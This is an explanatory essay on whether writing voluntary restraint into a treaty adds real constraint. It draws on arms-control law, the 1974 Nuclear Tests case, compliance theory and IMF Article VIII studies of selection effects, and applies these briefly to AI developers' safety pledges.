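# Does writing voluntary restraint into a treaty add real constraint? Arms control, soft law and the commitments of AI developers

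## What makes a promise binding, and what would count as added constraint?

Voluntary restraint means that a state or company holds back from something it is able to do and that nobody can force it to give up. It can be written into a treaty or only announced. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. France did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. In July 1974 the French president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. None of the four states has tested in the atmosphere since that round ended.

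Does a party behave differently after writing restraint into a treaty than it would after publicly promising the same thing? This question now also arises for artificial intelligence, because companies that build the most capable systems have published promises about when they would hold back.

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international bodies that is binding under international law. A pledge is a public promise that its maker does not intend to be legally binding. A unilateral declaration is a statement that one state makes on its own, and it may be a pledge or something stronger. Soft law means written standards, such as guidelines for multinational companies, that are not legally binding but still guide conduct.

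Lawyers mostly use "codification" for writing down customary law. Here it has the narrower sense of turning restraint that a party already observes into a treaty obligation, as when the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 followed the American renunciation of those weapons. Treaty obligations can be negative (duties to refrain from something) or positive (duties to do something, such as destroy stocks, file reports, admit inspectors or pass a law). Verification is checking on the parties by agreed or tolerated means, such as inspections, data exchange and satellites.

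### How a treaty binds, and how a state gets out

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. If a treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed it becomes bound only when it ratifies, that is, when it formally tells the other parties that it consents. Between signing and ratifying, article 18 obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that has signed a ban can therefore end this obligation by announcing that it will not ratify.

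Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in force in good faith, and article 27 bars them from using domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it (article 34), which is why Australia could not hold France to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which France never joined.

Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the injured one may then suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the others can suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement. A single party can also suspend its own performance if the breach specially affects it, or if a breach by any party radically changes the position of all of them. Arms control is the natural example of the last case, since one party's secret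 arsenal weakens every other party's reason to go without one. The remedy is awkward for a treaty meant to secure restraint, because it lets the other parties stop restraining themselves.

Article 54 allows a party to withdraw on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires twelve months' notice. Most arms-control treaties do have an exit clause. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that they mostly copy it from the 1963 test ban, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. Each party judges this for itself, but the drafters included the clause to narrow what some might have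 taken for an unconditional right to leave. A government can therefore leave such a treaty, but it must do so openly and be willing to assert that such events have occurred.

The Vienna Convention entered into force in January 1980 and applies only to treaties concluded after that. Its rules apply to the arms-control treaties of the 1960s and 1970s only if those rules are also customary law, as lawyers generally consider the main ones to be.

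### Degrees of legal force

It would be convenient if promises came in two kinds, binding and not. Abbott and colleagues replaced that division with three scales. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct under international law. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have handed to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each can vary without the others. Some of their codings:

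| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan on environment and development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

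Like the US–Soviet treaties, the 1963 test ban is legally binding and quite precise, and it delegates almost no authority to anyone. Verification does not correspond closely to any of the three scales. The two superpowers gave no outside body the power to rule on their treaties, but they monitored each other closely by satellite. A treaty with little delegation can therefore have good verification or lack it.

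Treaty form does not guarantee strong obligation either. Members of the International Monetary Fund promise in its articles to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, and the nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. States even expect one another to drop some formally binding agreements, known as "political treaties", when interests change. Abbott and colleagues note in passing that an expressly non-binding text can have exactly the same content as a treaty. This makes a fair comparison possible, because we can hold the content fixed and vary only the legal form.

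What would the legal form then add? Under a binding agreement a state can make legal claims, invoke legal procedures and use legal remedies. Under a non-binding one it can appeal to norms and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this leads to much difference in practice where there is no strong delegation. They did observe that states take great care over how they frame agreements, which suggests that states believe it does. This is fairly weak evidence, since a cautious legal adviser will fight over wording whatever its likely effect on conduct. Nor is a preference for weaker forms proof of bad faith. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states, firms and activists often prefer "soft" arrangements because these have advantages of their own. (They use the word broadly, so that it also covers binding treaties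 with vague terms or weak delegation.)

### France's promise of 1974

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) is the hard case between a pledge and a treaty. France had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, mainly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. In May 1973 Australia asked the Court to declare further tests unlawful and order France to stop. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and never appeared. That June the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests causing fallout on Australian territory. France tested again in July and August, and again in the summer of 1974.

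Over the same months of 1974, French officials began to say that the atmospheric tests were ending. On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's series was complete. Two days later, a diplomatic note to New Zealand described the coming tests as the last of their type "in the normal course of events". The president dropped that qualification at his July press conference. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone pointed out that he had left out the qualification, he confirmed that he had.

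Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September that France's plan to test underground was no assurance against further atmospheric tests, and that Australia had no legal protection. The International Court of Justice, however, held that a public statement binds a state if the state intends to be bound. The statement can take any form, spoken or written, and it is binding even if other states offer nothing in return and do not accept it. The Court added that such statements should be read restrictively, because they limit a state's freedom of action. But it found that the French statements, taken as a whole, committed France to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. Because this gave Australia what it wanted, the Court decided by nine votes to six that the claim no longer had any object.

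The finding of intent is the easiest part of the ruling to doubt. France had consistently maintained that its tests broke no rule, it had boycotted the case, and none of its officials had said they were taking on a legal duty. The judges inferred the intent from the content and circumstances of the statements.

Later practice has kept the doctrine narrow. The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, concluded that a declaration creates obligations only if someone with authority to bind the state makes it in clear and specific terms. It also cited two 1986 cases in which the Court found no legal undertaking in official statements. A state can probably avoid being legally bound by a pledge if it keeps the wording vague.

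A binding declaration, though, can be harder to leave than a treaty, at least on paper. The International Law Commission held that a state may not revoke one arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's own terms, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. To withdraw from the 1963 test ban treaty, a party only has to decide for itself that its supreme interests are at stake.

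France's promise also covered only what its words stated. In June 1995 the French president announced a final series of eight tests in the South Pacific, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995*. The tests were to be underground. New Zealand tried to reopen the parallel case it had brought in 1973, but the Court dismissed the attempt in *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) because the earlier judgment had concerned atmospheric tests.

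### Compliance, effectiveness and added constraint

France has complied perfectly with its 1974 undertaking. Compliance means only that behaviour matches an obligation, whatever the cause. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legal force because including it would have made it impossible to ask whether legal force increases compliance.

They also give an example of how little compliance can mean. Suppose drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour on a road. A speed limit of 55 will get full compliance and slow nobody down, while a vague sign telling them to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. The limit lacks depth, meaning it does not require drivers to change what they would have done anyway.

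Effectiveness is a separate question, about whether an agreement reduces the problem that led to it. For the test ban, that problem included radioactive fallout. An agreement can have perfect compliance and still do little about the problem if the worst polluter doesn't join. It can also look effective because of something unrelated, such as a new technique that makes the banned activity unnecessary.

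Added constraint is the difference between what a party does under a treaty and what it would have done under a pledge with the same content. Suppose a state would carry out ten tests in a decade if it had promised nothing, three under a pledge and one under a treaty. The treaty prevents nine tests compared with no promise, even though the state breaks it once. But a pledge would have prevented seven of those, so the treaty's added constraint is the remaining two. A study that compares treaty members with states that promised nothing will attribute all nine to the treaty, and perhaps more, because states that are willing to comply are the most likely to join (the selection effect).

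The difference can also stay at zero for decades and then appear in a single year, when a government finds a strong reason to do what it gave up. It can be negative too, if negotiators turn a broad pledge into a narrow text with an exit clause.

By this measure the French case is poor evidence for the power of legal obligation. The Court announced the obligation in December 1974, after France had finished its last atmospheric series and decided to test underground. The first communiqué attributed the change to the stage the weapons programme had reached. When France had a reason to test again, in 1995, it could do so underground, so it never had much reason to break its promise about the atmosphere. The interim order of 1973 is better evidence, because France still wanted to test in the atmosphere then, and it did so despite the order. *Word Made Law*, a contemporary journal comment on *Nuclear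 Tests*, raises the possibility that nuclear powers would have ignored an unfavourable final ruling as well.

Outside pressure may still have mattered. Australia and New Zealand had protested for years, and the lawsuits may have sped up the move to underground testing or made French ministers speak more plainly. If so, the pressure worked before any court had found France bound.

### From states to companies

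Most promises on AI come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many appear in frontier safety frameworks, a developer's published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. Because a company is not a state, it cannot join a treaty under the Vienna Convention. Its public statements also cannot become law in the way French press statements did, because the International Law Commission's principles concern declarations by states.

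A developer's pledge is therefore two steps away from a treaty obligation. First, the company's promise has to become a duty that somebody can enforce against it, through a contract, a regulator or a statute. Second, states have to commit to one another to impose that domestic duty and keep it in place. So an AI treaty would have to contain positive obligations even if its only purpose were to restrain developers. Governments would have to pass and apply laws, and a government whose legislature refused to pass them would still be in breach.

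Each step is measured against what would happen without it. If a national law alone would hold a developer to its promise, the treaty does not change that developer's conduct as long as the law stands. The treaty could still make the law somewhat harder to repeal and lead other countries to pass similar laws.

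## How could a treaty change behaviour that a state has already chosen?

A state that turns existing restraint into a treaty obligation does not change its behaviour by signing. The treaty can matter only if the state later finds a reason to abandon that restraint. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether the legal obligation would then make a difference. Sceptics think states keep their treaties mainly because the treaties require so little of them. Their opponents think governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from unclear wording or a lack of means to comply.

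### Why good compliance may prove little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set out the sceptical case. They accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties and that enforcement has played little part in this. They denied that more demanding treaties could also do without enforcement. Their argument has five steps:

1. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that its members would keep breaking.
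2. Most existing treaties therefore require only modest departures from what the members would have done anyway.
3. A state gains little by breaking such a treaty even if nobody punishes it, so weak enforcement is enough.
4. A deeper treaty makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs heavier punishment to survive.
5. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore no evidence that states would keep deep ones without enforcement.

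They illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by three-quarters has harmed music in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces. Anyone who counts treaty breaches without asking how hard the treaties were to keep makes the same error.

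The link between depth and punishment comes from a model of two states that each set tariffs at 100 percent and could agree to cut them equally. Both gain if both cut, but either would do better in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods. Let G be the cheat's one-off gain and L its loss in each period of suspension. If a state values each period at 95 percent of the one before, as the model assumes, then T periods of suspension deter cheating when

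G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ)

The bracket comes to about 1.85 for two periods and never exceeds 19, however long the suspension lasts. As the tariff cuts get deeper, G rises faster than L. In Downs and colleagues' example, sustaining a 5 percent cut requires the threat of a two-period suspension, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. Those figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the example. More generally, a state that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. The punishment does not have to match the harm to the victim, and no central authority has to impose it.

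Cold War arms control fits this account fairly well. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40 percent by 1985. The treaties at the end of the Cold War went much further. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues hesitated to count these as deep treaties that needed no enforcement, because the Soviet system that supplied the baseline no longer existed. Their doubt is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because a sceptic can always attribute a deep cut without enforcement to a change in what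 the parties wanted.

Their environmental example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is closer to codification. It required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before ratification. Downs and colleagues cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. In trade, by contrast, governments accepted deeper obligations and stronger enforcement together. Under the old trade rules, an accused state could veto a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization's members gave up that veto and made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objects.

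By this standard, a treaty that codifies existing restraint is about as shallow as treaties get. But Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth from the situation at signing, or from the trend before it, and both baselines go out of date. A ban on a weapon nobody wants becomes deep if the weapon later turns out to be useful. By their logic, drafters also have little reason to provide for heavy punishment when nobody is tempted to break the restraint, so the treaty may lack the enforcement it needs once the temptation arises. Codification adds constraint only if something about the legal form itself makes the restraint harder to abandon.

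### Breaches without bad faith

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out the view that Downs and colleagues attacked, which its critics call "managerial". It starts by assuming that states tend to comply with their treaties. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could. For example, it is unclear how a count of compliance should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

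They give three reasons why the assumption is plausible. Governments lack the resources to reassess every commitment, so they follow the existing rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. States also help write the treaties they join, and work out their interests in the process. And officials, like other people, generally feel obliged to obey the law.

On this view, most breaches have innocent causes. The wording may be unclear, the state may lack the money or expertise to do what it promised, or social and economic changes may take longer than expected. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. The remedies are assistance, openness about what each state is doing, and better ways of settling disputes.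 If a state is acting in bad faith, persistent questioning removes its excuses until it has to comply or openly defy the rule.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water, and tankers widely exceeded the limits. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that those officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since checking and punishment improved together, we cannot tell from this case which of them raised compliance.

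The managerial explanation of breaches applies poorly to codified restraint. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A state that is already refraining has shown that it can, so if it later breaks a clear ban, it probably wanted to.

States have deliberately broken arms control treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Robert Kaufman, a historian of the interwar naval treaties whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Technical assistance would not have prevented these violations. The United States missed most of them, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

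### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) assumes, without testing it, that breaking a treaty harms a state more than breaking a non-binding agreement, all else equal. He has in mind mainly a loss of reputation, sometimes with direct sanctions as well. His later book, *How International Law Works* (2008), rests on three incentives, as summarised by the political scientist Thompson. Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop cooperating in return, retaliation is the fear that they will punish the breach, and reputation is the need to look trustworthy to future partners.

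Reputation can restrain a state only if other governments learn of a breach, trust the state's promises less as a result, and can refuse it something it wants. The loss of trust may be limited to one area, since a state can have a good reputation in trade and a poor one in arms control. These conditions also apply to a broken pledge, so a treaty adds constraint only if governments think worse of a state for breaking a treaty than for breaking a clear public promise.

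Chayes and Chayes give an example that seems to support this. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, they argue, a Soviet missile defence would have been lawful, and the United States would have responded with its own or with some other suitable move. They argue that building the same system in breach of the treaty would have caused outrage and damaged relations in every area. But this compares a treaty with no promise at all. If a Soviet leader had publicly pledged not to build the system and then built it, that would probably have caused outrage too.

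A real breach of the treaty had milder consequences. The Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of the country and facing outwards. The United States protested for years and linked progress on later agreements to the dispute, but it never seriously pursued withdrawal. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. American pressure evidently had some effect, and the treaty gave it a clear basis. But the radar was a much smaller breach than a national missile defence would have been, so we can infer little from it about a breach that would have shifted the military balance.

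Reciprocity constrains a state only if it values other states' restraint and they can end that restraint in response. Two rivals can constrain each other this way without a treaty, since each can resume the activity when it sees the other do so. A treaty adds constraint if it brings in states that would not otherwise have restrained themselves, because a state that was already restraining itself then has more to lose by resuming. Reciprocity does not constrain a state that gave up a weapon unilaterally and did not care whether others followed.

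Reciprocity is hard to target in a treaty with many parties, because resuming the activity also harms the members that kept their word. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, casts doubt on whether any of Guzman's three incentives really works for treaties such as the one that set up the International Criminal Court. Chayes and Chayes are more hopeful. They think members often keep complying despite a few breaches, because they still gain from the arrangement, although a serious violation by a major power could bring it down.

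A state can retaliate without a formal enforcement clause if it is willing to bear the burden of punishing a breach. The political scientist Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that fear of punishment helped to hold some US–Soviet arms agreements together, although the treaties had no enforcement provisions. Reputation and reciprocity also depend on information, as Dai points out, so legal form adds little when a breach goes undetected. Treaties differ greatly in how they provide that information.

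### Courts, officials and voters

In the United States and many other countries, treaties become part of domestic law. A government that wants to abandon its restraint may then have to defend that decision in its own courts. This works only if the constitution or a statute gives the treaty domestic legal force, someone has the right to sue, the courts are willing to rule on the subject, and the legislature leaves the obligation in place. Chayes and Chayes cite a 1972 ruling in which an American federal appeals court held that Congress may denounce treaties if it sees fit, and that the other branches can do nothing about it. Domestic law can therefore constrain a president more than it constrains the state as a whole.

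A legislature can also turn a pledge into a statute without a treaty. Domestic law therefore counts towards the constraint a treaty adds only if the treaty leads the legislature to pass a law it would not otherwise have passed, or makes a law harder to repeal.

Treaties can also work through officials who never consider breaking them. Once a rule is in force, government departments ordinarily presume that staff will follow it, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade reluctant colleagues. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration favoured a reading of the ABM Treaty that would have permitted full testing of a space-based missile defence system, but Congress insisted on the stricter traditional reading. The Defense Department then set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile defence programme, to check every proposed test against detailed internal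 rules.

According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the administration had set those rules itself. They were classified, Soviet lawyers had not approved them, and the unit usually cleared tests because of design limits that outsiders might not be able to observe. The treaty therefore shaped what engineers tested, but under an interpretation that suited the government. This mechanism works only if officials have a say over the activity and leaders do not overrule or bypass them. A secret programme run by a few trusted people avoids the review.

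A presidential order based on a pledge can set up much the same routine, but a later president can usually cancel the order without telling another government.

Voters, campaigners and opposition parties may punish a government for breaking its word. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, an international institution such as a treaty changes the outcome only if supporters of compliance can win with its help and would lose without it. Critics of compliance may also mobilise against the institution.

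This mechanism may not need a binding text. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contained human rights promises by Eastern European governments but is expressly non-binding. Activists could quote the promises back at those governments. Chayes and Chayes count the human rights agreements, including this one, as an important catalyst of the revolutions against authoritarian governments in the 1980s. A treaty probably gives opponents a stronger argument than a pledge does, particularly where voters care about legality, but the example suggests that much of the effect comes from having an agreed public text.

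### Clearer lines and harder exits

Restraint often ends gradually. A government moves from research to testing to limited production, and describes each step as consistent with its promise. A treaty can make this harder if its wording separates permitted from forbidden conduct and outsiders can observe which one a state is engaged in. Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had placed other radars up to 400 kilometres from the border and could still argue that they were on the country's periphery. The Krasnoyarsk radar was 700 kilometres from the border, which made that argument much harder, and the Soviet Union claimed instead that the radar tracked objects in space.

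A pledge can be as precise as a treaty, but negotiating a treaty gives each party a reason to press the others on what their words mean, while the author of a pledge can keep it vague. Precision also has a drawback, because parties read an exact list of prohibitions as permission for everything else. World trade rules banned import quotas, for example, so American trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steel producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States.

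Finally, leaving a treaty may do a government more political damage than dropping a pledge. A government can let a pledge lapse without any formal act, but withdrawing from a treaty normally requires notice and a public explanation. The Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty because it expected abrogation to do it more political damage at home. The prospect of such damage restrains a government only if somebody is prepared to punish it for leaving, so it has little effect on a government that is proud to leave and whose supporters approve.

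### Why governments often choose weaker forms

Governments often settle for something weaker than a treaty, even if a treaty would make their promises more credible. Guzman explains this by comparing treaties with commercial contracts. When a company breaks a contract, it pays damages to the other side. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, but the injured state gains little or nothing from that loss, so the two together are worse off. Governments that think a breach is possible may therefore prefer an agreement they can break with less harm to their reputation, even though they know this makes a breach more likely.

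States also often avoid committing to dispute settlement. Guzman notes that most agreements, including treaties, have no mandatory procedure for it. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that about half have some provision on disputes, though its form varies greatly. The share was under a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements.

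Writing restraint into a treaty also takes time, whereas a pledge can take effect the day a leader announces it. The United Nations held its first policy meeting on the ozone layer in 1977. The convention that governments adopted in 1985 required no cuts, and binding cuts followed only in 1987. The conference on the law of the sea lasted more than ten years, and the United States, which had sponsored the talks, then rejected the result. During negotiations, a government may even delay restraint it would otherwise have offered freely, so that it has something to trade.

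Ratification can also fail. American presidents need the Senate's consent for a formal treaty, though they conclude most international agreements in other ways. A defeat may weaken the restraint, because opponents at home and rivals abroad see how little support it has.

Getting many states to join a treaty can require concessions that leave it with little substance. Downs and colleagues describe the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution scheme, as reaching consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased. Chayes and Chayes see more value in treaties that start weak. The ozone convention of 1985 led to a promise to halve chlorofluorocarbon use and then, in 1990, to an agreement to phase it out completely. When governments sign a weak treaty, it is hard to tell whether it will be strengthened later. The immediate danger of writing existing restraint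 into a treaty is that a state may start to treat the narrower treaty text as the full extent of its promise.

Finally, treaties are hard to change. Amending one usually means repeating the ratification process, and a dissatisfied party can block the amendment or decline to accept it. Some treaties reduce this problem by letting members adjust technical annexes by vote. Informal agreements avoid most of it. Governments can reach them quickly and quietly, revise them as circumstances change and renounce them with less embarrassment. They can use them even when the stakes are high, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

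These advantages are among the reasons Abbott and Snidal thought states may prefer softer arrangements on their merits. But Guzman and Meyer report in *International Soft Law* that scholars have reached no consensus on why states use soft law, or even on whether it is a coherent category.

Legal form, depth and monitoring also affect one another in negotiations. A government may accept a demanding promise only if it is non-binding, or a binding one only if it is vague. A treaty and a pledge on the same subject therefore often differ in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of legal form.

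### A worked illustration

Invented numbers can illustrate how temptation, detection and legal form together affect a state's choice. Suppose that each year a state could gain something by breaking its promise of restraint, and that any gain between 0 and 100 is equally likely. If others detect the breach, the state loses 40 under a pledge and 60 under a treaty. The example assumes, as Guzman does, that a state loses more by breaking a treaty, so it cannot be evidence for that premise. The state breaks its promise whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected.

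| Chance of detection | Expected cost under a pledge | Yearly chance of breach under a pledge | Expected cost under a treaty | Yearly chance of breach under a treaty | Added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 64% | 54 | 46% | 18 percentage points |
| 10% | 4 | 96% | 6 | 94% | 2 percentage points |

The same treaty adds nine times as much constraint when the detection rate is 90% as when it is 10%. Under the pledge alone, raising detection from 10% to 90% cuts the chance of breach by 32 percentage points, which is more than the treaty achieves at either rate. A treaty with 60% detection deters as much as a pledge with 90%, since a breach carries an expected loss of 36 in both cases.

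Now suppose that the state never gains more than 30 from a breach. At 90% detection, breaking the pledge already carries an expected loss of 36, so the state never breaks it and the treaty adds nothing. An observer would see perfect compliance and might well credit the treaty. At 10% detection the treaty has a modest effect, lowering the chance of breach from about 87% under the pledge to 80%.

The example also shows why governments in Guzman's account hesitate. At 90% detection, the average yearly penalty (the chance of breach multiplied by the expected loss from it) rises from 23.0 under the pledge to 24.8 under the treaty, because each remaining breach brings a larger loss. At 10% detection it also rises by 1.8, from 3.8 to 5.6. For the same increase in penalty, the treaty prevents 18 breaches per hundred years of temptation at 90% detection but only two at 10%.

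### What lawful withdrawal does to the result

So far the state could abandon its restraint only by breaking its promise. Suppose instead that the treaty has an exit clause, and that using it brings criticism at home and abroad equivalent to a loss of 20. The state will choose whichever way out has the smaller expected loss. At 90% detection, the expected loss from cheating is 54, so the state leaves the treaty whenever the gain exceeds 20. The yearly chance that restraint ends rises from 46% to 80%. Doubling the penalty for breach would not change this, because the state would still leave rather than cheat.

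If the state could abandon the pledge only by breaking it, restraint under the pledge would end in 64% of years. The pledge would now constrain the state more than the treaty does, so the treaty's added constraint would be negative. This could happen if the public saw the pledge as permanent but accepted the treaty's exit clause as a normal part of the bargain. Usually, though, a state can also retract a pledge openly. If the penalty for retracting it is 10, restraint under the pledge ends in 90% of years, and the treaty adds 10 points. If the penalty is the same as for leaving the treaty, the treaty adds nothing.

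When the chance of detection is 10%, the exit clause makes no difference. Cheating under the treaty has an expected loss of only 6, so a state that wants to stop holding back will cheat in secret and remain a member. The chances of breach stay at 94% and 96%.

A notice period restores some of the treaty's force. If a state must wait a year for its withdrawal to take effect, it cannot use withdrawal to exploit an opportunity that lasts a few months. It must break the treaty or let the opportunity pass, and with a 90% chance of detection, its chance of abandoning restraint returns to 46%. However, the US–Soviet arms control treaties allowed withdrawal on short notice, and a new weapon can stay useful for decades. A state that waits out the notice period loses little of such a weapon's value, although its rivals gain time to respond.

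## Do treaties change behaviour, or do they attract states that would have complied anyway?

That illustration used invented numbers, so it can't show whether a real treaty has ever changed what a state did. To find out, political scientists compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not. The most thorough debate about how to interpret these comparisons concerns a monetary treaty rather than an arms control treaty. It began when Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined Article VIII of the agreement governing the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

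A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international business, such as imports or interest on foreign loans. When a local importer owes money abroad, the authorities have to make foreign currency available. Governments short of foreign currency often want to refuse.

Accepting the IMF's Article VIII resembles codifying voluntary restraint more than the monetary subject suggests. The duty is mostly to refrain from restricting current payments. Members can put off accepting it indefinitely and meanwhile keep the restrictions they had when they joined. Simmons estimates that about half had still not accepted after 30 years. A country cannot withdraw its acceptance. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) points out that the IMF usually urges a country to accept only after it has removed most or all of its restrictions. Acceptance then gives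 legal form to what the country is already doing.

### What Simmons measured

Simmons used 3,100 yearly observations of 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, each recording whether the country restricted payments that year. By von Stein's count of the same data, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of years, and the others in 76 percent. But much of that 50-point gap may have other causes. For instance, countries that traded more were quicker to accept the article, and countries borrowing from the IMF were slower.

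To allow for such differences, Simmons used a logit model, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The factors included swings in import and export prices, the balance of payments, economic growth, currency reserves, IMF loans and the number of years since the country last had restrictions. For two countries alike in these respects, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87 percent for one that had not accepted Article VIII and 69 percent for one that had.

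The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions, then faded. After five years without restrictions, the chance of new ones was 5.8 percent for uncommitted countries and 3.5 percent for committed ones, and after six years Simmons found virtually no effect. She concluded that the legal commitment matters most in the first few years, before the officials who ran the controls disperse and businesses adjust to open payments. The effect shrank partly because uncommitted countries also became less likely to impose new restrictions. A commitment can't lower a 5.8 percent risk by more than 5.8 points, and a fall to 3.5 percent is still a reduction of two-fifths.

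Simmons argues that investors enforce the commitment by taking their business away from governments that break it. The IMF itself rarely punishes anyone, and committed countries that were using its loans were more likely to have restrictions. Committed countries with a strong rule of law had restrictions much less often. The probability was 45 percentage points lower for a country one standard deviation above the average on that measure than for a country one standard deviation below it. Democracy made no difference. Some governments seem to have ignored the obligation. The Dominican Republic had restrictions in all 31 years of its commitment, although the IMF's board can approve temporary restrictions and Simmons did not separate approved ones from breaches.

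She compared committed and uncommitted countries as though the listed factors covered every relevant difference between them. She acknowledged in a footnote that countries do not accept Article VIII at random and that she did not model their choice in this part of the analysis.

### What remained after von Stein modelled selection

Von Stein compares the problem to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it. If sick people take it and healthy people do not, doctors can learn little about the drug by comparing the two groups' health afterwards. Governments that accept Article VIII may likewise differ from the rest in ways that do not appear in any economic statistic, such as a new finance minister's belief in open markets.

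The timing supports this suspicion. Among countries that eventually signed (her word for accepting the article), the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. In those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

Countries that signed might have been preparing for the obligation beforehand, in which case the treaty would explain some of their earlier compliance. Von Stein doubts this. The IMF pressed countries to liberalise first and raised the legal commitment later. Countries complied most in the year they signed and somewhat less afterwards, which is not what we would expect if they were trying to build a reputation. Future signatories also had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed, even long before signing.

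To remove the bias, von Stein adapted a selection model developed by the economist James Heckman. In simplified form it has two parts:

- inclination to sign = measured factors + μ
- inclination to restrict = measured factors + ε

The terms μ and ε stand for influences the data leave out, μ for those on signing and ε for those on restrictions. If the two are uncorrelated, an ordinary model gives the right answer. But a government devoted to open markets will have a high μ, because it is keen to sign, and a low ε, because it dislikes restrictions. An ordinary model then counts the effect of the government's convictions as an effect of the treaty. Heckman's method estimates the correlation between μ and ε along with the model's other parameters.

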